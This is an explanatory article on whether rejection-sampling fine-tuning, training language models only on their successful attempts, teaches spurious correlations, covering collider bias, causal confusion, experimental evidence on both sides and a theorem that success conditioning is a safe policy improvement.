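# Does training only on successful attempts teach models false connections?

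## How training on successful attempts works, and how selection creates correlations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its developers first train it on a huge body of writing, then train it further on particular skills, such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. This further training, called fine-tuning, often uses the model's own work. The model attempts each task many times, and the developers check the results, discard the failed attempts and train the model to imitate the rest. Keeping only the attempts whose final result passes a check is called outcome filtering, and the whole procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

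Selecting attempts by their outcome can make two features correlated even if they were unrelated before the selection. A model that imitates the selected attempts may then learn a spurious dependency, in which it relies on a feature that predicts the next step in successful attempts but does not help cause success. Such a model could do well on tasks like the ones it trained on and fail on tasks where the correlation no longer holds.

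The worry matters because outcome filtering is common. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a "standard paradigm for training LLM agents", which are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Most existing pipelines for software agents keep the verified attempts and drop the failures, according to *FailForge* (2026). The collections have grown large. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with 155,144 successful attempts from a single public corpus. The idea is also used outside language models. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same principle under several names across machine learning, and Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the example of robots that practise a task and then train on their own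 successful runs.

### The loop, step by step

*STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the loop a form that later work still refers to. The method needs a pretrained model, a set of problems with known answers, and a handful of worked examples (ten, say) that show some reasoning before the answer. It then runs as follows.

1. The model receives the worked examples and a new problem, and writes out its reasoning followed by an answer.
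2. A program compares that answer with the known one.
3. If the two match, the attempt goes into a training set. If they differ, it drops out.
4. The developers fine-tune the original model on this training set. They go back to the original each time, and do not keep training the latest version, in order to avoid overfitting.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

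A trajectory is the full record of one attempt: the prompt, every step the model takes and anything the environment returns. A policy gives the probability of each possible next step, given what has happened so far. Here, the policy is the trained model. The loop samples trajectories from a policy, filters them and trains a new policy on those that remain.

No step in the loop checks the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues assume that reasoning that ends in a right answer is generally better than reasoning that ends in a wrong one, and the filter depends on that assumption. The filter also excludes problems the model never solves, so STaR adds a second pass with the correct answer as a hint. With both passes, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The same model scored 12.5 points lower when trained to answer without reasoning,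 and a model thirty times its size scored 73.0%.

The filter also has a justification from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Suppose that an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer ŷ equals the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. Write r for the reasoning and x for the problem. The direction in which to change the model so as to raise its expected reward is then the average, over sampled attempts, of

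1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x),

where the second factor is the change that makes that particular attempt more likely. For a failed attempt the first factor is zero, so the attempt contributes nothing. Discarding failures is what this formula prescribes. STaR departs from it in two respects: it takes only the model's single most likely attempt at each problem, and it makes many training steps on one batch of attempts before sampling new ones.

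*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave RFT its name. The researchers sampled far more attempts per question but ran the loop only once. For each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their model produced 100 attempts with some randomness in the choice of words. They removed attempts with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, then kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the combination. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for a 13-billion one, but a 33-billion model gained nothing (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The 33-billion model produced more correct attempts per question than the smaller models (about 89, against 53 for the smallest),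 but they were nearly all alike, with fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, against more than five for the smallest model. The variety of the correct attempts evidently matters as much as their number.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method called ReST-EM. It samples many attempts per problem, scores each one 0 or 1, fine-tunes the base model on the successes, and repeats for a few rounds. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, an older statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step reweights the sampled attempts by their reward, and the second fits the model to the reweighted sample. When rewards are only 0 or 1, reweighting is the same as discarding the failures. On this account, RFT is a single round of ReST-EM, and STaR is a version that samples one attempt per problem. Singh and colleagues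 tested ReST-EM with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems, where it clearly outperformed fine-tuning on human solutions. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which they attributed to overfitting on a small set of problems.

The simplest version of the loop samples attempts at random from the policy and trains on all the successful ones and nothing else. A perfect fit to this data would turn the policy into the success-conditioned policy π+, which is the distribution of next steps in successful trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a step under π+ is its probability under the old policy, multiplied by the chance of success after the step and divided by the chance of success before it. STaR and RFT only approximate π+, because STaR takes the single most likely attempt and adds attempts generated with hints, while RFT removes near-duplicates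 and adds human-written solutions.

Developers of recent models use the loop as one of several training stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that went through a first stage of reinforcement learning and then generated training data. The model produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). DeepSeek added general material to bring the set to 800,000 examples, went back to its base model and fine-tuned it on the full set, and then applied more reinforcement learning. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B were trained in a similar way, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

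*Marathoner* (2026) gives typical numbers for agents. A strong model, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 programming tasks in each of three agent programs. An attempt counted as a success only if the result passed all of the task's unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. That left 40,820 successful attempts, about a quarter of the total if Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each program. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, was then fine-tuned on them. Qwen3.5-9B learned from another model's attempts rather than its own, but the selection is the same.

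Some developers check more than the result. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents makes four attempts at each question. Its developers favour questions on which the retained attempts agree, to guard against lucky guesses.

### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

Statisticians knew about the problem of selected data long before anyone trained a language model. They call its source a collider, a variable that two others both cause, because the arrows from the two causes collide at it in a causal diagram. *Collider Stratification Bias I* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with professional basketball. Suppose that height and running speed are unrelated in the general population, but both help a player reach the National Basketball Association. A short player in the league probably has some other outstanding gift, and speed is a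 likely one, so height and speed are correlated among the league's players. This correlation comes entirely from looking only at those who got in.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2018) repeats an example from earlier work that shows how strong the effect can be. Of 100 guests at a party, half eat tainted sandwiches and ten arrive with the flu. The two are unrelated, so five of the ten with flu eat the sandwiches. Either the tainted food or the flu is enough to cause a fever, and a doctor sees only the guests with a fever. Of the fifty who ate the sandwiches, five have the flu, but all five who did not eat them have it, so tainted food would seem to the doctor to protect strongly against flu.

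The effect is also called Berkson's paradox, after a Mayo Clinic statistician and physician who drew attention to it in 1946 using figures on hospital patients. In Berkson's example, 3% of the population has an inflamed gallbladder, and the rate is the same for people with and without diabetes. Both conditions make a hospital stay more likely. Among the hospital's patients, 28 of 576 diabetics (4.9%) have the inflammation, compared with 1,326 of the 40,362 others (3.3%). The two illnesses therefore appear positively correlated in the hospital, the opposite of the party example. Selection on a common effect can push a correlation in either direction, so knowing only that "selection creates bias" doesn't help much in predicting what a filter will do.

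Outcome filtering has the same structure. Success is the collider, the features of a trajectory that affect success are its causes, and throwing away the failures is equivalent to surveying only hospital patients. The resulting correlations hold among the selected cases and work well for guessing one feature of such a case from another. But correlations of this kind "do not support counterfactuals", as *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) puts it in discussing admission to a selective college that takes strong students and strong athletes. If a student who got in as an athlete had lacked the athletic talent, they would have been rejected, and their grades would have been no better.

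### When selection links two features and when it does not

For two yes-or-no features, epidemiologists have known an exact rule for decades. It uses the odds ratio. The odds of a feature are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The odds ratio of two features is the odds of one when the other is present, divided by its odds when the other is absent. An odds ratio of 1 means the features are not associated. Below 1, they tend to replace each other, and above 1, they tend to occur together.

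Let p11 be the share of all attempts with both features, p10 the share with only the first, p01 the share with only the second and p00 the share with neither. The odds ratio before selection is then (p11·p00)/(p10·p01). Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the probabilities that attempts of these four kinds survive the filter. Filtering multiplies each share by its own s and divides all four by the same overall survival rate. The overall rate cancels out of the ratio, and what remains is

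odds ratio after selection = odds ratio before selection × (s11·s00)/(s10·s01).

Nguyen and colleagues derive the factor for features that start out independent and note that it also holds for features that are already associated. The factor does not depend on how common each feature was.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. It uses a sound method in half of them. Half of the 1,000 also contain a shortcut cue, such as a code comment that gives away the expected output. The two are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs in 250 attempts. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has the method, the cue or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. The table compares this with a different kind of task, where the probability is 0.8 with both, 0.4 with only one and 0.2 with neither.

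| Attempts with | Number | Success if either one is enough | Kept | Success if the effects multiply | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound method and cue | 250 | 0.9 | 225 | 0.8 | 200 |
| sound method only | 250 | 0.9 | 225 | 0.4 | 100 |
| cue only | 250 | 0.9 | 225 | 0.4 | 100 |
| neither | 250 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.2 | 50 |

When either the cue or the sound method is enough to pass, 700 attempts survive. The cue appears in 225 of the 450 that use the sound method (50%) and in 225 of the 250 that do not (90%). The rule gives (0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9), or 0.11. Two unconnected features have become strongly negatively associated, even though every attempt the filter kept had really passed.

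With the other set of probabilities, the factor is (0.8 × 0.2)/(0.4 × 0.4), which is exactly 1. The cue appears in 200 of the 300 surviving attempts with the sound method and in 100 of the 150 without it. Both proportions are two thirds, so the cue's presence carries no information about the method. Selection has still made the cue more common, because the cue doubles the chance of success.

Filtering for success links two features when one can substitute for the other. If a cue makes the method unnecessary, then a success without the method is a sign that the cue was there, just as a fever without the sandwiches was a sign of flu. Filtering does not link features that affect independent requirements, all of which an attempt must meet. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the model both understands the question and gets the arithmetic right, and that careful reading affects only the understanding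 and careful calculation only the arithmetic. The probability of success is then a product of two separate numbers, so the factor in the rule equals 1, and careful reading and careful calculation stay unlinked among the successes.

The method and the cue can also be complements, the opposite of substitutes. If they raised the success rate from 0.1 to 0.9 only when both were present, the factor would be 9, and the two would tend to appear together in the kept attempts. Berkson's hospital is a mild case. People with both illnesses entered the sample at a rate of 0.0093, well above the rate of about 0.006 expected from multiplying the separate effects, and the odds ratio in the sample was 1.5.

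However, the effects of two features can multiply only if the resulting success rate is at most 100%. If attempts succeed 30% of the time with neither feature and 60% with either one alone, attempts with both would have to succeed 120% of the time for the factor to equal 1. Since they can succeed at most 100% of the time, the factor is at most 0.83. So on tasks that a model already solves often, two features that each help a great deal must be partial substitutes. Features that help only a little can still multiply. For example, success rates of 50% with neither, 60% with either one alone and 72% with both give a factor of exactly 1. On hard tasks, where success rates start lower, larger effects can also multiply.

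The discarded failures can also contain a correlation. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if each of two features raises the chance of success whether or not the other is present, then the features must be negatively correlated among the successes, the failures or both. In the case where the effects multiply, the features are uncorrelated among the successes but have an odds ratio of 0.44 among the failures.

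*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) extends the result beyond yes-or-no features. It models the logarithm of the probability of selection as δ0 + δ1X + δ2Y + δ3XY, where X and Y are the two features and δ3 measures how far their joint effect on that probability departs from the product of their separate effects. If Y is a yes-or-no feature, selection shifts the logarithm of the odds ratio by exactly δ3. If Y is normally distributed with variance σ², as the length of the model's reasoning might roughly be, selection shifts the slope of the line relating Y to X by δ3σ². When X and Y were already associated before selection, a δ3 of zero leaves the odds ratio unchanged, but other measures, such as ratios of plain percentages, may still change.

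So far both features have influenced success. Filtering creates no correlation for a feature that neither influences success nor is connected to anything that does, because its presence leaves every s unchanged and the factor is 1. But a useless feature often occurs alongside a useful one. Suppose the comments that reveal the output mostly appear in files with an old-fashioned header, which is present in 90% of attempts with the cue and 10% of those without. The header has no effect on success, yet among the 700 surviving attempts in the first case it is present in 50% of those that use the sound method and 82% of those that do not, an odds ratio of 0.22. A model that chose its method based on the header would have a spurious dependency in the full sense.

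### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that training on successes teaches false connections combines three claims, and each can be true while the next is false. The first is that selection creates a correlation, which anyone with the kept and discarded attempts can check by counting. Whether it does depends on the four survival probabilities, and selection creates no correlation where the effects multiply.

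There is good reason to expect the model to learn the correlation, because training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data. According to *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), a model trained on selected data learns P(Y|X,S), the probability of Y given X and selection, instead of P(Y|X). McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, argues that language models can in this way learn a dependence between things that are independent in the world, and that the effect is stronger when the input doesn't determine the right answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, describe the target of STaR in nearly the same terms, as the distribution of reasoning given the problem and a correct answer.

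In the example, where the cue is in the prompt and the method comes later, a model that fitted the 700 attempts perfectly would use the sound method 50% of the time when it saw the cue and 90% of the time when it did not. A real model may not fit them perfectly, because it may be unable to detect the cue, the informative combinations may be too rare, or habits from earlier training may outweigh a few thousand examples. Finding out whether a model has learned the correlation requires changing only the cue in the prompt and checking whether the model's next step changes, since counting features in the training set cannot show this.

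The last claim, that the learned reliance does harm, does not follow from the other two. As long as the comments reveal the output, a model that skips the sound method when it sees one does no worse, since it succeeds 90% of the time either way. Now suppose the comments go out of date, so that the model succeeds 90% of the time with the sound method and 10% without it. On tasks without a comment, the model succeeds 82% of the time. On tasks with one, it uses the method half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Whether that is harm depends on the comparison. The model is no worse off than before the filtered training, when it also used the method half the time and had the same success rate. But it is 32 points behind a model that uses the method nine times in ten regardless of comments.

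A cue that works more often during training can leave the model performing worse than it did at the start. If copying from the comment succeeded 90% of the time during training and the sound method only 60% on the same tasks, filtering would cut the use of the method on those tasks from 50% to 40%. The success rate would then drop to 42% once the comments were out of date.

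## The case that filtering on success teaches false connections

In the programming example above, the cue was in the prompt. An attempt with many steps also produces cues, because everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next. If an attempt succeeds despite a mistake, the filter keeps the whole attempt, including the mistake. Training then teaches the model to reproduce both the mistake and whatever came after it.

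Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this argument about language models in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* and backed it with experiments. In one example from the paper, a model must work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. She has half the money, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice that. The model correctly adds the gifts to get $45. It then doubles the wallet's price to $200, which is unnecessary. Finally, it halves the original price to get $50 and subtracts $45 to reach the right answer, $5. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this solution.

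### Why a useless step gets credit

Fine-tuning gives the doubling the same weight as the halving. With N₊ kept attempts, training minimizes

−(1/N₊) Σᵢ Σₜ log π(yᵢ,ₜ | yᵢ,<ₜ, xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the problem, yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th piece of text in attempt i, and yᵢ,<ₜ is everything the model wrote before it. No term in the sum depends on whether that piece of text helped. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that this loss and the reward formula behind STaR push the model in the same direction, so the problem is not peculiar to imitation: any method that rewards a whole attempt for its result also rewards the steps that didn't contribute. Even a method that grades single steps can leave the gap open. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a second model to find harmful steps in failed attempts and excludes them from training, but it gives every step of a successful attempt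 full weight.

The formula also shows how a useless step can become a cue. The model learns to predict each step from all the text before it, so in Betty's case it learns to predict the halving from text that contains the doubling. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model trained this way is likely to form a false causal association between the useless step and the valid one that follows. On a new problem, a stray doubling could then prompt a halving the problem doesn't call for.

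Filtering also removes the evidence that a mistake is dangerous. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 attempts contain a certain mistake and the model recovers in 60 of them, while 640 of the other 800 attempts succeed. Among the 700 kept attempts, all 60 that contain the mistake also contain a successful repair, because filtering removed the 140 that the mistake ruined. A model that fits the kept data will predict a successful repair every time the mistake occurs, and that prediction is false on unfamiliar problems, where the repair may not work.

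### Causal confusion

The idea of a false causal association comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two neural networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both learn to predict the driver's actions well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard drives well, but the other brakes only when the light is already on, because it has learned to treat an effect of braking as its cause.

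The light predicts braking well because a driver who was braking a moment ago has the light on and is usually still braking. Developers normally check a model on recordings they left out of training, but the light predicts braking in those too, so the check doesn't reveal the fault. The correlation breaks down only when the network takes control, because the light then depends on the network's own braking. Finding the fault in advance requires an intervention, such as switching the light on by hand and watching whether the expert brakes. In the notation of causal inference, copying recordings yields only p(A | X), the probability of action A when observation X happens to occur, while reliable driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when someone sets the observation to X.

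de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings and scored lower when it played. They also point to earlier results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that could see the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one that could not (0.834 against 0.989), but it covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

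None of these experiments filtered on success. The correlation between light and braking comes from a common cause, the braking a moment earlier, whereas a filter creates correlations by selecting on a common effect. But a language model that imitates successful attempts is much like the driving network, because it learns only from which steps follow which, and once it is in use, its own output becomes its input.

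Imitation learning still has no general fix for the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the best-known cases, including driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped and policies that simply repeat their last action. Each has needed its own fix, unless developers could have an expert correct the learner while it was in control. At least one earlier paper denies that learners confuse causes. It attributes the failures to covariate shift, in which the learner's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover.

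### Training on more and more correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems, with solutions, in the style of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on growing amounts of this data. Its error rate fell slowly, in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of problems. Doubling the data therefore removed about 10% of the errors on GSM8K and 3% on MATH.

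They then applied RFT. The fine-tuned model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept up to four correct solutions per problem, choosing those that differed most from one another. They trained the original pretrained model on these solutions. This worked better than training on the stronger models' solutions at every data size, and the gain was about as large as from doubling the number of problems. Part of the advantage came from having several solutions per problem, but even one self-generated solution per problem beat one from GPT-4 or Gemini by more than 1%. The researchers attribute this to a model's own solutions being closer to what it would write anyway, so it can fit them without memorizing. The paper that introduced the worry about false connections therefore also contains strong evidence for filtering.

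Setlur and colleagues kept the number of problems fixed at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct self-generated solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. The error rate levelled off, and on GSM8K it rose. They attribute this to bad steps that checking the answer does not detect and that further training amplifies.

Overfitting could also explain the curve, since later solutions to the same problem tend to repeat earlier ones. *Better, Faster* (2026) found a similar rise and fall over five rounds of STaR and ReST-EM on medical questions, and suggests overfitting on easy examples as the reason. A decline isn't inevitable, however. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) kept one correct solution per question, replaced the whole set every round, and still obtained gains.

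Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, come close to testing whether training on many solutions to few problems is harmful in itself. They compared 128 attempts at each of 500 problems with 4 attempts at each of 16,000, kept the correct ones and trained other models on them. The results were virtually identical, which is evidence against the simple view that repetition ruins the model. However, the researchers held the total roughly constant, so they did not test whether adding ever more solutions stops helping.

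A rise in average accuracy can also hide losses. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), three rounds of STaR raised accuracy on one set of problems from 55.0% to 60.6%. The paper counts 149 problems as learned and 106 as corrupted. False connections would cause such losses, but so would other side effects of training. On MATH-500, a standard test set, the same three rounds corrupted only one problem.

### Inserting bad steps on purpose

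To test their explanation, Setlur and colleagues added bad steps to the training data. They took wrong solutions from the fine-tuned model and had it continue several times from each intermediate step to find the steps that most often led to a wrong answer. They then inserted the worst steps at random points in successful solutions. In one printed example, after the step showing that Carl has taken 16 marbles from a jar, an inserted step adds 12 to get 28. The solution then returns to 16 and reaches the correct total of 41. All the altered solutions still ended in the right answer, so they would all pass the filter.

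A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that generated the originals. When the researchers inspected its output, they found that it also often produced more incorrect steps of this kind. They could repair the damage by also training on failed attempts, as a later section describes.

The experiment shows that such steps do harm even when every solution ends correctly. Because the researchers deliberately added the most damaging steps they could find, it doesn't show that filtering a model's natural attempts makes such steps more common. In the numerical example above, filtering reduces the share of attempts containing the mistake from 20% (200 of 1,000) to 8.6% (60 of 700), because attempts that contain it fail more often. The same reasoning underlies a theorem, discussed in the next section, that seems to contradict the whole case against filtering.

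The inserted steps also differ from mistakes a model makes by itself, which later steps may repair or build on. The model wrote the rest of Carl's solution without the detour, so nothing in it depends on the 28. The drop in accuracy could mean that the trained model writes more bad steps or that it has come to rely on them as cues for good ones. The inspection of its output supports the first explanation, which is simpler. To show reliance, the researchers would have had to alter such steps in unfinished solutions, as with the cue in the programming example.

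*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) gives some idea of how much harm comes from copying every action in a successful run. It trained agents for satellite-image tasks on successful runs that contained failed actions followed by recoveries. In one version, the agent could still see the failed actions but was not trained to produce them, which reduced invalid actions by 5.3 and 5.7 percentage points in two comparisons.

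### How many bad steps get through

Filtering alone makes harmful steps rarer, but real pipelines do more than filter. Setlur and colleagues kept the four most dissimilar correct solutions to each problem, and dissimilar solutions are more likely to be odd. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts are correct, 58 of them nearly identical and two with a pointless detour. If four were chosen at random, solutions with the detour would make up about 3% of the training data for that problem on average. The four most dissimilar solutions would probably include both, raising their share to 50%. This could make a rare fault common, though the experiments did not measure whether it did.

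Direct counts suggest that flawed solutions often pass the filter. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined ten solutions with correct answers from each of two models and judged four from one model and two from the other to be fundamentally flawed. The reference answers may also be wrong. Setlur and colleagues took theirs from GPT-4 and Gemini, and one solution they print as correct gives 16 as the number of binary digits in the hexadecimal number 1AB3, which has 13.

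The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning can grow quickly as problems get harder. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. All the training solutions were valid. On the hardest problems within the training range, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems harder than any in training, 31.6% did, and a filter that checked only answers would have kept them all. A training loop that moves on to harder problems could therefore collect more and more flawed solutions. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) also criticizes answer-only filters on these grounds.

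### Later tests of the harm

The closest later test is Misra, Vinod and Dai's *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026). They introduced realistic errors into GSM8K solutions in 360 different ways and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. But the corruption most like the mistakes a success filter lets through, wrong reasoning with the right final answer, did the least damage. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last. A later stage of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to about 60%, and even the model that started out worst ended less than two percentage points below the one trained on clean solutions. If that holds for larger models, developers who follow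 filtered training with reinforcement learning have less reason to worry.

Yu and colleagues pose a more direct challenge. They collected 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions from one model and trained other models on one set or the other. On mathematics tests, the models trained only on incorrect solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. Their accuracy also improved on the problems whose incorrect solutions they had studied. If models readily learned false rules from bad steps, the models trained on incorrect solutions should have been much less accurate. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learn how to organize a long solution, and that an error in a single step does not prevent this.

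Whether wrong solutions help or hurt training seems to depend on the kind of error. Chandra and colleagues also found that ordinary wrong solutions are useful for training, but they then tested solutions that were wrong throughout, with made-up formulas and false lemmas. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 23% on competition mathematics after training on correct-answer solutions. It scored 18% when thoroughly flawed solutions made up 25% of the training mix, 14% when they made up half, and 8% when they made up all of it. The steps that Setlur and colleagues inserted, chosen because they usually lead to failure, are probably more like these thoroughly flawed solutions than like the slips in an ordinary wrong solution.

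Learning to include needless steps is a milder case. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculated every quantity in a problem, relevant or not, it did the same on new problems, averaging 2.5 unneeded quantities per solution. 40% of its solutions had none, compared with 99.9% for a model trained on solutions without unneeded quantities.

### Whether models rely on irrelevant cues

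Copying a useless step wastes effort, but the stronger claim is that models come to depend on such steps. Language models can pick up a correlation created by discarding data. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that all the remaining positive ones mentioned the ambiance and none of the negative ones did. A model trained on these reviews learned to predict a positive verdict whenever a review mentioned the ambiance. The filter was designed to create this correlation, and a success filter would usually create a much weaker one.

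Weaker regularities can also pass the filter. Tülu 3, a publicly released model, sometimes adds "i hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to the model's fine-tuning data. The habit disappeared when the researchers removed the phrase from the data, and its frequency changed when they varied the share of examples that contained it. The phrase is harmless, but training gave the model no way to distinguish it from the relevant parts of an answer.

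An irrelevant word choice can also affect whether a model gets the answer right. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) describes a problem on which a small Qwen model's chance of success depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block" earlier in its solution, although the two words meant the same thing there. The researchers attribute this to superficial patterns in the training data but do not trace it to filtering.

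Puduppully and colleagues tested for such a dependency. In all their training problems, the question asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, and the model seemed to select only the steps it needed. The researchers then changed only which quantity the question asked for. The share of correct solutions that included unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on problems with more irrelevant information. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities were steps toward the answer to the original question. The model had partly learned to calculate toward the end of the chain, which had always been where the answer was during training.

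## The case that imitating success is a safe improvement

Keeping only successful attempts tends to make harmful steps rarer. Russo uses this to prove that if a model exactly reproduced the distribution of steps in its own successful attempts, it would succeed at least as often as before, whatever correlations the selection had created.

### What an exact fit would do

The state s is everything relevant to the next step. For a language model, this is the prompt and all the text so far. The old policy, π0, takes step a with probability π0(a|s). V(s) is the probability that an attempt that has reached s will succeed if the old policy makes all the later choices. Q(s,a) is the same probability once the model has taken step a from s.

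By Bayes' rule, the distribution of steps at s in successful attempts is

π+(a|s) = P(a and success | s) / P(success | s) = π0(a|s) · Q(s,a) / V(s).

The advantage A(s,a) is Q(s,a) minus V(s), so the formula equals π0(a|s) · (1 + A(s,a)/V(s)). Steps become more common if they raise the chance of success and less common if they lower it.

Suppose a model takes a harmful step in 30% of its attempts, and succeeds 40% of the time with the step and 80% without it. Of 1,000 attempts, 300 contain the step and 120 of those succeed, while 560 of the other 700 succeed. The step therefore appears in 120 of the 680 successful attempts kept for training, or 17.6%. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) gives the matching formula for failed attempts, π0(a|s) · (1 − Q(s,a)) / (1 − V(s)). By that formula, the step appears in 56% of the failures.

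If nothing else about the model changes, reducing the step's share to 17.6% raises the success rate from 68% to 72.9%. Each further round of sampling, filtering and exact fitting halves the odds of the step, so its share falls to 9.7% after the second round and below 1% after the sixth. This is the opposite of the amplification Setlur and colleagues describe.

### The optimization problem behind the filter

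Reinforcement learning methods often limit how far a single update can move a policy, because the Q values come from the old policy's attempts and become unreliable once the new policy reaches different states. The region within this limit is called a trust region, and developers usually choose its size. Russo proves that success conditioning, the update from π0 to π+, exactly solves a trust-region problem, even though developers who filter and fine-tune never set one up.

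The quantity it maximizes is the average advantage of the new policy's steps in the states that the old policy visits. The limit applies to the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, which at a given state is

χ² = Σₐ (π(a|s) − π0(a|s))² / π0(a|s).

The data determine the size of the trust region, through a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = Σₐ π0(a|s) · (A(s,a)/V(s))².

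Action-influence is large when the model's choice of step greatly affects its chance of success, and zero when the choice has no effect. The full problem averages both quantities over states, weighting each state by how often successful attempts visit it.

To prove this at a single state s, let c(a) = π(a|s)/π0(a|s) − 1 be the relative change in the probability of step a, and let g(a) = A(s,a)/V(s) be its relative advantage. Apart from a constant factor, the task is to maximize the average of c·g under the old policy while keeping the average of c² no larger than the average of g². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of c·g is at most the square root of the product of the averages of c² and g². Because of the limit on c², this is at most the average of g². Setting c = g reaches this maximum and gives the formula for π+.

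The same algebra shows that three quantities are equal at every state: the relative gain from choosing the next step by π+, the χ² divergence between π+ and π0, and the action-influence. In the harmful-step example, all three are 0.073, matching the 7.3% relative gain from 68% to 72.9%.

The identity covers using π+ for one step and the old policy afterwards, but the guarantee extends to whole attempts. Using π+ for one step does not lower the chance of success from any state. If the model also uses π+ for a second step, its chance of success from whatever state the first step leads to is at least as high as under the old policy, so using π+ for two steps is at least as good as using it for one. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so using π+ for the whole attempt raises the chance of success from any state s by a relative amount of at least I(s). The overall success rate stays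 the same only if none of the model's choices affect its chance of success.

Russo also suggests using the identity to gauge improvement without running the new model and checking its results, which can be expensive. Calculating the χ² divergence requires only the two models' next-step probabilities along successful attempts that developers already have. If the divergence is close to zero for an accurately fitted model, the filtering has achieved little. How well this measure works in large-scale training is an open question.

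### Safe because it changes so little

When exact success conditioning fails, it typically does so by hardly changing the policy. Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One machine pays out with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. A player who picks at random wins half the time, and 50.5% of those wins come from the better machine. A player who imitates those wins therefore picks the better machine 50.5% of the time. This raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the gain from always picking the better machine.

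The action-influence here is 0.0001, because the choice of arm barely affects the result. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by only 0.505/0.495, so the player needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99% of the time. With enough data, a method that compared the two arms' records could switch to the better one immediately.

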